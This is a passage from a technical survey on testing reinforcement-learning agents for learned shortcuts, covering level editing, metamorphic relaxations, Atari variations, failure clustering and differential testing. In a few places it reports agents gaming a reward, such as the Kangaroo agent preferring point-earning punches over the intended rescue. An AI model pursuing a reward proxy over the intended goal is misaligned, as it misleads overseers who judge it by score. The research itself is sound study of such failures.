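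Broad edits matter more than a varied starting point. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) edit the instructions given to an agent as well as the rooms and objects around it. One version started with single-room levels containing one object and one-step instructions, and built up everything else through edits. Its agents eventually did about as well as those whose training started from varied random levels. Editing the instructions also lets a search expose more. If all the training instructions were the same, an agent could ignore them without penalty, and changing the rooms would not reveal it.

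Writing edits is still easier than writing the list for a named-feature audit. A list of every pattern that 20 yes/no properties can form would have 3.5 billion entries, whereas the designer needs only 20 edits, each of which switches one property. Together the edits can reach all of the roughly one million combinations of those properties, and regret shows which combinations the agent handles badly. The designer still has to think of which properties can vary, but doesn't have to guess how they might predict reward.

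An edit can also be useful even if it is rare. Suppose an editor has 50 equally likely edits and applies 12 at a time. Any particular edit appears in about 22% of the edited levels, and any particular pair in about 4%. Pairs matter when an agent relies on two cues and reversing either one alone leaves its answer right, as in Alavi's classifier. A level with only one cue reversed would have no regret, so the search would have no basis for keeping it. Applying several edits at once can reverse both cues in the same level, but if the editor lacks an edit, the search will never produce it, however many levels it tries.

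The most permissive editor for a maze would put any tile on any square. It would move the cheese out of the corner even if no one had suspected that the corner mattered. It would also produce levels with two cheeses or no mouse, and many others that can't be solved or have no clear intended outcome. But it could change only what the tiles describe, so it couldn't lengthen the episodes for the agent that kept collecting shields, or give the agent that followed its partner a partner that was wrong.

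### Showing the levels to a person

The search leaves a store of levels, which held 4,096 in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments. A person could compare the store with a fresh sample from the generator. In the corner task, a large share of levels with the cheese outside the corner would be a strong hint. The store contained a higher share of distinguishing levels than the generator produced, except in the keys-and-chests task with estimated regret. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted those levels using a label they already had, so the result doesn't show that someone without the label would notice the pattern among thousands of levels with different wall layouts.

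A level and its edited copy are easier to compare. If the mouse succeeds on the original and fails on the copy, at least one of the 12 edits must be responsible. The tester can undo them one at a time and run the mouse after each change. If the mouse succeeds again when the cheese is moved back, the cheese's position mattered. This takes about a dozen runs, or a few more if the agent behaves randomly. It can miss the cause when either of two edits would make the mouse fail on its own. ACCEL creates such pairs in normal operation, so the tester only needs to record which level each copy came from.

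These methods train the agent on the levels they find. As the mouse learns to go to the cheese, its regret on the distinguishing levels falls and other levels replace them in the store. By the end of a successful run, the agent may have lost the shortcut and the store may hold little trace of it. Saving copies of the store throughout training would preserve evidence of it. Another option is to train an agent in the ordinary way, then run the search without training it further, as MADRID did with its football team.

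## Telling a learned shortcut from a hard or unsolvable level

When a mouse gets no reward on an edited level, the failure reveals a spurious regularity only if the mouse ran to its usual corner out of habit. It may instead have lacked the skill to get through an unusually long maze, or the cheese may have been unreachable.

In software testing, a test oracle is a rule for deciding whether an observed behaviour is a fault. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) defines the oracle problem as the situation where nobody can specify exactly what a program should do on a given input. With trained agents, the difficulty is that some failures are unavoidable. Let $P(\pi,\theta)$ be the probability that agent $\pi$ fails on level $\theta$, and $P^*(\theta)$ the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. The agent is at fault if $P(\pi,\theta)>P^*(\theta)$. A tester can estimate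 $P(\pi,\theta)$ by running the agent, but finding $P^*(\theta)$ requires knowing the best possible play.

### Making the level easier

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) avoids calculating $P^*$ by comparing two levels. If a change makes a level easier and the agent does worse, the agent must be at fault. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's results on two inputs relate as they should, even when nobody knows the correct result for either.

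Formally, level $\theta'$ relaxes level $\theta$ if, for every policy on $\theta$, there is a policy on $\theta'$ that succeeds whenever the first one does, given the same random events. The lowest achievable failure probability on $\theta'$ is then no higher than on $\theta$. If the agent fails more often on the easier level, it follows that

$$P(\pi,\theta')>P(\pi,\theta)\ge P^*(\theta)\ge P^*(\theta').$$

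The same reasoning works for returns. If the best possible return on $\theta'$ is at least as high as on $\theta$, then the drop in the agent's return is a lower bound on its regret:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta')\ge V^R(\pi;\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta').$$

Suppose a corner-seeking mouse starts in the centre of the empty five-by-five grid with the cheese in the top-left corner, and earns 0.73. The tester then moves the cheese to the square directly below the mouse. The mouse could now reach the cheese in one step, but it runs to the corner and earns nothing, so its regret is at least 0.73 (and is actually 1). The tester can get this lower bound without calculating the best possible return. An unsolvable level can't cause a false alarm here, because relaxing a level that the mouse has solved always gives a solvable level.

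The change must also break the regularity. Removing a wall doesn't make a maze harder, but it leaves the cheese in the corner. Mirroring the maze is more useful, provided that the rules of the game are symmetrical. It keeps the maze exactly as hard and moves the cheese to the top-right corner, even if the tester never suspected that corners mattered. Passing such tests is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, as Gross and colleagues note, since a mouse that does equally badly on both levels also passes.

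Eniser and colleagues tested the idea on three games: driving on a two-lane highway, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs over rough ground. They made situations easier by removing a car, lowering the ground or smoothing the terrain, and harder by doing the reverse. For each situation, they tried up to 500 harder versions. If the agent failed less often on any of these than on the original, the agent was at fault in the original.

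The highway game was simple enough to calculate when the agent was at fault. On average, relaxations identified 553.2 of the 588.7 such situations, or 94%. In the landing game, a separate search showed that at least half of the agent's failures were unavoidable, so a tester who treated every crash as a fault would often have been wrong. These are good results for separating avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, but the experiments didn't examine what caused the avoidable failures, so we can't tell how many came from learned regularities.

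Eniser and colleagues recommend small changes to a level, because an agent that copes with one level is unlikely to fail on a much easier one. This advice is sensible for finding clumsiness, but it matters less for finding shortcuts, since the corner-seeking mouse can fail even when the cheese is right beside it.

### Deriving relaxations from a model

Someone still has to know which changes make a level easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, automate this step for classical planning problems, which have no randomness and come with a complete description of every variable and action. Their program divides the variables into groups, compares two situations within each group, and adds up the results to get a number $D$ that satisfies

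$$D(\theta,\theta')\le h^*(\theta)-h^*(\theta'),$$

where $h^*$ is the cost of the cheapest solution. If $c$ is the cost of the agent's own solution, the agent is at fault on $\theta'$ whenever

$$c(\theta)-c(\theta')<D(\theta,\theta').$$

This catches more faults than asking whether the agent did worse on an easier level. If the cheese moves from four steps away to one, $D$ can be 3, and a mouse that still takes four steps is at fault even though it did no worse than before. $D$ can also be negative, which allows comparisons with slightly harder levels. Moving the cheese to a neighbouring open square adds at most one step to the shortest route, because the mouse could walk to the old position and take one more step. So a mouse that used to arrive in four steps and now never arrives is at fault.

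Eisenhut and colleagues tested agents on nine kinds of planning problem. The simplest version of their method changed one variable at a time and compared each test situation with at most ten altered ones. In a satellite problem, it found faults in 42.7% of the situations, while all the compared methods together found them in 58.4%. In a robot gripper problem, the figures were 11.0% and 84.1%. A more elaborate version, which shared information between situations and also searched for better solutions, found faults in 58.1% of the satellite situations and 84.1% of the gripper situations.

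A fault here means any suboptimal solution, so many faults may be small detours. The method also needs a complete model, which most game simulators don't provide. It can alter only the variables in that model, so it has the same limitation as the level editors described earlier.

### Simplified Atari games

Another way to check that a change doesn't make a game harder is to have people play both versions. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on classic Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in the running game's memory. Most of the variations simplify the game, for example by removing enemies.

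Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with six algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games. They also recruited 160 people and kept the results of 128, leaving out those who stopped playing or had technical problems. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played a variation for 15.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games in this part of the study. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chased the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze. The table gives scores before and after some of the variations, for people and for agents trained with three of the algorithms.

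| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong: opponent still while the ball approaches the agent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
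| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues measure the percentage change in an agent's advantage over random play. A change of −100% means the agent has become no better than random. The DQN agent's change in Pong was −86%. IMPALA coped best of the six algorithms, but its agents still lost more than half their advantage in 10 of the 15 games.

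The human comparison has weaknesses. Everyone played the variation last, so practice probably accounts for some of the improvement. Only about eight people played each game, so the individual averages are imprecise. The sample instruction page in the paper also mentions the change ("All cars are stopped"), a hint the agents didn't get.

Human scores are useful even if a variation isn't strictly easier, because they show what a player can achieve. In Kangaroo, removing the enemies also removes the points for punching them, so the best possible score may have fallen, and a lower score alone wouldn't prove a fault in the agent. But people still averaged 2,431 points after the change, so an agent that scores 0 is clearly at fault.

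These tests are promising for finding regularities no one has named, because a tester can stop the cars in Freeway without knowing what the agent relies on. Earlier work had already identified the cue in Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's height to predict where the ball will be.

### Unfamiliar pictures

Blüml and colleagues treat the falling scores as evidence that agents consistently learn shortcuts. But the changed games also look different from anything the agent saw in training, and an unfamiliar picture can disrupt a neural network that hasn't learned any shortcut. Turning the paddle and ball red doesn't affect how Breakout works, but it cut the PPO agent's score from 391 to 4. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by one pixel cut the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 1,314.

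Some agents in the study received information about objects instead of the ordinary picture, so their results partly test the objection. Changing the colours in River Raid cut the ordinary PPO agent's score from 16,186 to 368, while the score of a PPO agent trained on masks showing where the objects were fell only from 7,948 to 7,638. Unfamiliar colours therefore explain some of the drops, but not the results in Kangaroo and Seaquest, where all the object-based agents scored 0 once the enemies were gone.

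A screen without enemies is still an unfamiliar input, even when the agent receives it as a list of objects. But unfamiliar input doesn't always lower an agent's score. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, the DQN agent's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031.

The drops show that the agents were at fault, but not that each failure came from a learned shortcut. A score of 0 in Freeway could come from an agent that waits for a gap to open in stationary traffic, or from one whose network no longer recognises the road. The way to tell these apart is again to watch whether the agent still does something competently.

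### Checking that another policy can solve the level

A third approach is to find another policy that succeeds where the agent failed. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, run a set of $m$ policies on each candidate level and calculate

$$\text{difficulty}(\theta)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail}}{m} & \text{if at least one succeeds,}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if all fail.}\end{cases}$$

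With 15 policies, a level that 14 of them fail scores 0.93, and a level that all 15 fail scores 0. The method then groups levels by how varied the policies' runs are and how confident the policies are at the start, and keeps the hardest level in each group.

In four simplified Atari games, between about 40% and 90% of the candidate levels had a confirmed solution. Because the policies were strong, Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the other levels were impossible. But they trained all the policies for each game with the same script. If every policy had learned the same shortcut, they would all fail on a level that broke it, and the filter would discard the kind of level a tester was looking for.

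Policies trained this way can fail on the same levels. When one Space Invaders policy failed on a level with a confirmed solution, about 88% of a separate group of 20 policies failed on it too. In Breakout, the figure was about 24%. These failures may reflect difficulty rather than shortcuts, because the test counted only games lost within ten steps. If one policy in 20 avoids a shortcut and can solve the levels where the shortcut fails, a set of 15 has a $1-0.95^{15}$, or 54%, chance of including such a policy. If only one in 100 does, the chance is 14%.

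Even a policy that is poor in general can show that a level is solvable by solving it. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, compare an agent with versions of itself saved during training. If any saved version does better in some situation, the finished agent is at fault there. They also switch between saved versions partway through a solution, which can produce a better solution than any single version would find. In their tests on planning problems, this approach was competitive with the best existing methods and worked better when combined with them.

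Testing earlier saved versions of the agent could work well for shortcuts that strengthen during training. A half-trained mouse that wanders may reach cheese that the fully trained mouse never reaches, which proves that the level is solvable. This won't help if the shortcut appeared early and every saved version has it, but a person, a search program or a challenger agent trained on a different version of the generator might still find a solution. It would therefore be safer to set aside the levels that no policy solves and check a sample than to delete them all.

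### Coins collected in passing

A shortcut can also succeed by luck. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin could be anywhere. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had learned to find coins. The agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

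Another agent in the study did learn to seek coins and collected 71.70%, so seeking the right goal made a difference of less than 13 percentage points. A tester would need about 220 levels per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and also a coin-seeking agent for comparison.

The agent's route is more informative. A tester may not know what shortcut an agent has learned, but knows what it is supposed to pursue, and so can run the same level several times with only the coin moved. An agent that seeks the coin should change its route, while one that just runs right will take the same route each time until it happens to touch the coin. This reveals the habit even in runs where the agent collects the coin.

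### Wrong or missing rewards

All three approaches assume that the score is right. But the person who wrote the mouse's reward function might have known that the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and so given a reward of 1 for reaching that corner. This function works correctly on every level the generator makes. When an editor moves the cheese, the corner-seeking mouse still earns full reward. Its regret is 0, it does no worse on easier levels, and no other policy can beat it. A mouse that went to the cheese instead would miss the reward and appear faulty.

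Kangaroo has a milder version of this problem. The player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo but also earns points for punching enemies, and Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritize punching. In the original game, the PPO agent scored 13,525 points, more than four times an expert human's 3,035, so it looked superhuman when judged by score alone.

As a precaution, a separate program can check for the intended outcome, such as whether the mouse and the cheese are ever on the same square. This is easy in a maze but harder when the intended outcome is difficult to define, and someone who writes both programs may build the same assumption into each. Checking whether the agent's route changes when the goal moves doesn't require a reward.

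In other cases, the new levels have no reward. *CoinRun* tests a method for this called ACE. ACE recorded the first 50 time steps in each of 50 levels with displaced coins. It then compared these pictures with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at one typical picture for each candidate and choose the intended one. The agent trained on the new levels with the chosen function and reached the 71.70% mentioned above. Without a human choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates collected 65.42%.

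This suggests that a person can decide what the reward should be without first naming the regularity. But the experiment had only two goals to distinguish, and somebody had already moved the coins. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it generates the candidates, so it's hard to judge whether they would include the intended goal in a game with many regularities.

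## Grouping failures to find their common cause

A search can leave a tester with hundreds of levels on which the agent fails and some other policy succeeds. They could have hundreds of separate causes or a single one. Premise 4 requires somebody to trace the failures to a cause and state it precisely enough to fix the generator. Testers usually sort the failures into groups first, since a pattern that is easy to miss in one recording may be obvious in fifty similar ones. The procedure has six steps:

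1. Collect the failed episodes and set aside those that no known policy can solve.
2. Turn each episode into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers describing the level, the agent's behaviour or both.
3. Cluster the vectors, which means dividing them into groups whose members lie close together.
4. Describe what the members of each cluster have in common.
5. Check how often the description also fits successful episodes.
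6. Change the described feature, keep everything else the same, and run the agent again.

A common method for the third step is k-means. It starts with $k$ centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. Somebody has to choose $k$, and the silhouette score is a common guide. If an episode lies at an average distance $a$ from the rest of its own cluster and $b$ from the nearest other cluster, its score is

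$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

An episode's silhouette score is close to 1 if its cluster is compact and well separated from the others, and negative if the episode would fit better in another cluster. The tester tries several values of $k$, the number of clusters, and keeps the one with the highest average score.

### Two hundred failures in an invented maze

Suppose a mouse has trained in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the cheese and the mouse must fetch a key. A tester runs it on 2,000 edited levels, all solvable, and it fails on 200. The tester describes each failure by the cheese's position, the mouse's final square, the number of different squares it visited and the length of the shortest route. Clustering the failures produces three groups.

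In 110 failures, the mouse finished in the top-left corner and the cheese was somewhere else. When the tester moves the cheese to that corner, the mouse succeeds on 108 of these levels. When the tester moves the cheese to another square, the mouse still runs to the corner. These results confirm that the mouse goes to the corner rather than to the cheese.

In 30 failures, the mouse wandered around mazes with unusually long routes. Opening a wall to shorten the route let it solve 26 of them. These failures come from a lack of skill, so the generator should produce mazes with longer routes rather than change where it places the cheese.

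In the remaining 60, the mouse finished against the left-hand wall without the key. The tester sees in the pictures that 54 of these levels have a red door. Red doors appear in only 6 of the 1,800 successes and in none of the other failures, so the mouse fails on 90% of the levels with red doors. The color probably doesn't cause most of these failures, though, because the mouse still fails on 52 of the 54 levels when the tester paints their doors blue.

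The six failures with blue doors provide a better clue to the cause. In all 60 failed levels, the key is to the right of the door. When the tester moves the key to the left and leaves the door red, the mouse succeeds on 50 of the 54 red-door levels. The original generator always put the key on the left, so the mouse learned to look there. The editor happened to put the key on the right whenever it drew a red door, so more levels from the same editor would have made red doors look even more like the cause.

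The fifth step can also go wrong. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, discards a failure cluster if its centre falls inside a cluster of successful behaviour. This suits its aim of penalising bad decisions without penalising good ones. It would be a mistake in a search for shortcuts, because the mouse also runs to the corner when it succeeds. The comparison has to include the level as well as the behaviour.

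### Slice discovery and Domino

Researchers have studied this procedure most thoroughly for image classifiers, under the name slice discovery. A slice is a group of examples that share an attribute. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of networks trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these networks rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in one slice, the X-rays of patients who have no drain.

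A classifier underperforms on a slice $S$ if its average accuracy there is lower than elsewhere by more than some margin $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}\mid S=1]<\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}\mid S=0]-\epsilon.$$

Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 10 percentage points. A slice discovery method receives the classifier and a set of labelled images, but no slice labels, and returns groups of images. It has found $S$ if more than a chosen proportion of the images in one group belong to $S$.

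Their method, Domino, first converts each image to a vector $z$ using a network trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP. These networks give a picture and a phrase similar vectors if they have similar meanings. Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping clusters. It chooses the clusters to maximise

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

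where $y_i$ is the true label of image $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's answer. Ordinary clustering would use only the first two factors. The last two favour clusters whose members share a type of mistake, and $\gamma$ sets how much this counts against visual similarity. Finally, Domino averages the vectors in each cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and returns the phrase whose vector matches the difference best.

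Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings they built with known slices in photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings they made one kind of example rare, in others they mislabelled examples, and in the rest they planted a correlation between the label and an irrelevant attribute. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photographs with planted correlations, the first phrase it produced described the slice correctly 41% of the time.

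The planted correlations are the closest match to spurious regularities. For those in photographs, sorting the images by their true label and the classifier's answer worked better than Domino's mixture model, though it is a much simpler method. If a network relies on sky to detect birds, its false alarms will mostly be images of sky without birds, so the type of mistake nearly identifies the cue. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent would be to sort failures by what the agent did in place of the task, before trying anything more elaborate.

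The correlations in Domino's tests ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. When two labels are equally common and the attribute is too, even a correlation of 0.8 leaves one image in ten that breaks the pattern. Domino therefore had far more exceptions than a tester would get from a generator whose pattern breaks once in 10,000 levels. Later work has kept the same basic test. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares its method with Domino and counts how many of the ten most typical members of each discovered group belong to a known slice.

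### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A group of failures is only useful if somebody can work out what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning could do this. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described, for each group, where an object-detection network did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza". The groups came from Domino, a similar method called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of the network's errors, and the students didn't know which.

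Johnson and colleagues then gathered up to 40 photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general. They found enough photographs to judge 136 of the 180 descriptions. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

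Groups whose photographs had more in common were no more likely to lead to a correct description. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods' groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the methods pick out photographs that the network got wrong. A group might contain 20 misread photographs of trains in snow and leave out 200 others that the network recognised.

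The students also disagreed about what the groups showed. Three students described each group. For groups made by Domino and PlaneSpot, the three descriptions were all equivalent only 25% of the time and all different 30% of the time.

These results are a good reason not to trust a description just because it fits its group. They are a weaker objection to using groups to generate hypotheses, since developers can test each hypothesis afterwards. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) separates forming a hypothesis from validating it. Suppose a developer notices that a filter for abusive comments has wrongly flagged a few that mention Muslims. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, prompts a language model to find every comment in a dataset that mentions Muslims, including those that a keyword search would miss, and the developer can then measure the filter's error rate on them.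 *GH-ESD* (2025) builds a similar test into the search. It scores how strongly each object in a picture fits a hypothesis, and accepts the hypothesis only if errors become more common as the score rises.

Fresh examples would have corrected many of the students' mistakes, but they wouldn't have stopped the tester from blaming red doors, because the mouse fails on 90% of the editor's red-door levels. Fresh examples show whether a description predicts failure, and a feature that only accompanies the cause can predict it well. To find out whether the color causes the failures, the tester has to repaint the door, which is easier with a level generator than with a collection of photographs. Repainting can only reject a wrong description. The tester still has to think of the right one, which in the invented example depended on noticing six blue doors.

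### Grouping the failures of agents

Early work on agents clustered failures to measure how varied they were rather than to explain them. Biagiola and Tonella did this for Indago, their tool for altering levels. They clustered the failed levels with k-means, and separately clustered the agents' paths. They then measured how evenly each method's failures were spread over the clusters, from 0% if all of them fell into one cluster to 100% if every cluster had the same number.

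The two clusterings could lead to opposite conclusions. In the driving task, the genetic algorithm's failures scored 98% for the variety of the tracks but only 13% for the variety of the car's paths. A tester would have seen many kinds of failure when grouping the tracks, but little more than one when grouping the paths. If a shortcut caused the failures, grouping the paths would be more useful, because an agent with a fixed habit does the same thing in very different levels.

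Later methods record behaviour more specifically. *Zetta ζ* (2026) groups a robot's failures by the moment each one first departs from successful runs, so that the consequences of a mistake don't obscure the mistake itself. *DISEIL* (2026) used only the geometry of a task in which a robot arm pushes a block into place, and separated failures in which the arm never made proper contact from those in which it delivered the block almost upside down.

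### Explaining each failure first

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) describe failures before grouping them, rather than after. They show a video of each failure to a model that handles both pictures and text, and ask it for the likely cause. A language model then sorts the written explanations into categories several times, with differently worded instructions, and merges the results.

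They tested this on RoboFail, a collection of robot failures in kitchen tasks that experts had already sorted into eight types. A language model compared the explanations with the experts' and marked them as agreeing for 76% of the simulated videos and 57% of the real ones. The final categories covered all eight expert types. Asking a language model to assign each failure to a category scored 85.5% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken assignments, compared with 32.4% for choosing the category with the most similar text vector.

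A second experiment used the categories to choose where to gather training data. A wheeled robot was colliding with things in simulated offices, and the method attributed the collisions to causes such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and narrow gaps. Some of these matched causes that other researchers had found by hand. Gupta and colleagues gathered 40,000 extra training samples in places with these features, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. Spreading the same number of samples evenly over the building reduced it only to 34%.

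This is good evidence that the categories identified the right places, but weaker evidence for the stated causes, since extra practice where a robot often crashes should help even if the explanation is wrong. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations, and that no single set of categories is the correct one. When no one has named a regularity, the model may offer a familiar cause instead. It might explain the mouse's failure to find the key as poor exploration, which fits the recording but doesn't reveal that keys were always on the left.

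### ProbeAgent

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds checks at several stages. It studies language-model agents that edit code, repair data pipelines and deal with customers. When an agent fails, a language model records the mistake, the point where it happened, the condition that triggered it and a correction. The mistake might be that the agent computed a total but stopped without saving the requested report.

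The system next builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change other details. A spreadsheet might become a database, but the agent still has to save a file. If there are at least three siblings and the same mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them, the system attributes it to the agent's general behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way. Only 20 met that standard. For 26 the mistake recurred less often, for 48 it didn't recur at all, and 25 had too few siblings to judge. Many explanations that seem to account for a failure are therefore of little use for predicting what the agent will do next.

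The siblings all contain the suspected trigger, so they don't test whether the agent succeeds without it. A mouse that always runs to the corner would fail again in nearly any sibling where the cheese is elsewhere, even if the tester had wrongly blamed the colour of the floor. To catch this mistake, the tester would also need to rerun the original level with only the suspected trigger removed, as with the red doors.

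ProbeAgent then groups failures by their explanations, using text vectors and a language model that judges whether two failures have the same cause. A chain of similar pairs can link very different failures, so the failures in each group must also be more similar to each other than to anything outside it. Without this rule, one group contained 650 of the 961 failures. Finally, a language model describes each group, and the system accepts the description only if it covers every member and excludes the 15 most similar failures outside the group. For example, "fails at red doors" wouldn't pass for one group because six of its members had blue doors.

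From 1,244 failures, Huang and colleagues obtained 565 groups, 536 of which had acceptable descriptions. Two people then judged descriptions of 30 failures without knowing which ones the system had chosen. They accepted 90.0% of the descriptions the system had chosen and rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions taken from other groups. These results are much more encouraging than the students', but the test was easier because the judges decided whether a description matched a failure they could see, whereas the students' descriptions had to predict failures in other photographs.

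The largest group had 15 members, and 361 of the 565 groups contained only one failure, which can't reveal a common cause. These agents may fail in hundreds of unrelated ways, but the number of groups also depends on how distinct a group has to be. When Huang and colleagues varied this setting on the set of 961 failures, the number of groups ranged from 23 to 665.

### Too few failures to group

If a regularity holds in every level the generator can make, a tester who tests only those levels has no failures to cluster. The same problem affects image classifiers, which fit their training images almost perfectly, so *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a separate set of images. The whole grouping procedure therefore depends on earlier searches to find failures.

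A few failures can share properties by chance. If mazes have 20 yes/no properties, each true in half of all levels independently of the others, three levels chosen at random will all agree on any one property with probability 1/4, so they will share five of the 20 on average. Ten levels will share an average of 0.04. Small numbers of failures are common in practice. When fewer than four remain, DISEIL stops clustering and treats each as its own group, which happened in 15% to 21% of rounds.

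A tester can also cluster ordinary behaviour instead of failures. *Taxi* (2026) groups all the steps that language-model agents take, whether or not the run succeeds. In one case, this revealed thousands of searches that had wrongly returned no matches because a tool mishandled a certain kind of search pattern, even though none of those runs had failed. The tool's fault was visible in the agents' steps, but a shortcut leaves no such trace while it still works.

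### Similarities that the vector leaves out

Clustering can only group failures by what the vectors record. If the tester had described each failure by its wall layout alone, the 60 mice searching to the left of the door would have been scattered among the other failures. The tester therefore still has to choose which features to record, but the choice can be less exact than in a named-feature audit. Recording the mouse's final square was enough to group the missing-key failures together, even though the vectors did not include keys.

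Using a trained network to produce the vectors removes the need to write a list, but the network's training determines what counts as similar. When Eyuboglu and colleagues searched photographs for slices, CLIP's vectors worked better overall than the classifier's own internal activity, by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for planted correlations, probably because a classifier that relies on a cue has to represent it somewhere. CLIP learned from captions, so it is good at the kinds of similarity that people write about. CLIP and written explanations would both be poor choices for the maze agents that had learned to look for brightness in the green channel of the picture, because people would describe one goal as yellow and another as green.

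A tester can cluster the same failures separately by layout, by the agent's path and by its internal activity. Failures that share a cause may be spread across several clusters in one grouping but fall into the same cluster in another.

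## Comparing agents across versions of a generator

Designers fix bugs in their level generators, add obstacles and adjust the difficulty, so a project often has several versions of the same generator. Suppose version 1 always puts the cheese in the top-left corner and version 2, rewritten for an unrelated reason, puts it anywhere. A tester who has never thought about where the cheese goes can train a mouse on version 1, run it on version 2 and see its score fall.

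This is a form of differential testing, which in ordinary software testing means giving the same inputs to several programs that should behave alike and investigating any differences in their outputs. Nobody needs to know the correct output in advance, as He, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from the Test*. But a difference shows only that at least one program is wrong, not which one.

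A tester can run one agent on levels from two versions of a generator, or run two agents on the same levels. The full design combines these by training one agent on each version and testing both agents on both versions.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose the full design gives these average scores:

| | Levels from version 1 | Levels from version 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, trained on version 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
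| Agent 2, trained on version 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Agent 1's score drops by 0.35 from version 1 to version 2, and a tester who ran only that agent could not tell whether version 2 was simply harder. The full table makes this unlikely, because agent 2 does about equally well on both versions. Agent 2 beats agent 1 by 0.33 on version 2, and a tester who ran only that version could not tell whether agent 2 was simply better. This is also unlikely, because the two agents do about equally well on version 1.

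The difference between the two drops summarises the table. Write $V(\pi_i;G_j)$ for the average score of agent $i$ on levels from version $j$. Then

$$D=\big[V(\pi_1;G_1)-V(\pi_1;G_2)\big]-\big[V(\pi_2;G_1)-V(\pi_2;G_2)\big]=0.35-0.01=0.34.$$

If version 2 were harder by the same amount for both agents, that amount would appear in both brackets and cancel. An advantage that one agent held equally on both versions would also cancel.

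The separate scores show that agent 1 loses its advantage outside version 1, so the regularity is probably in version 1. If version 1 always put the cheese in the top-left corner and version 2 always put it in the top-right, each agent would do well on its own version and badly on the other, and $D$ would be even larger.

Agent 2 can also confirm, without a relaxation, that a level on which agent 1 failed is solvable.

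### Other causes of a gap

A large $D$ doesn't prove that agent 1 learned a shortcut. Suppose version 2 has longer mazes and both versions put the cheese anywhere. Agent 2 has practised on long mazes and agent 1 hasn't, which could produce the same table. The extra difficulty doesn't cancel because it affects only the agent that lacks the practice. The tester can check this by looking only at version 2 levels whose shortest routes are no longer than those in version 1. If agent 1 still does badly on them, maze length isn't the explanation.

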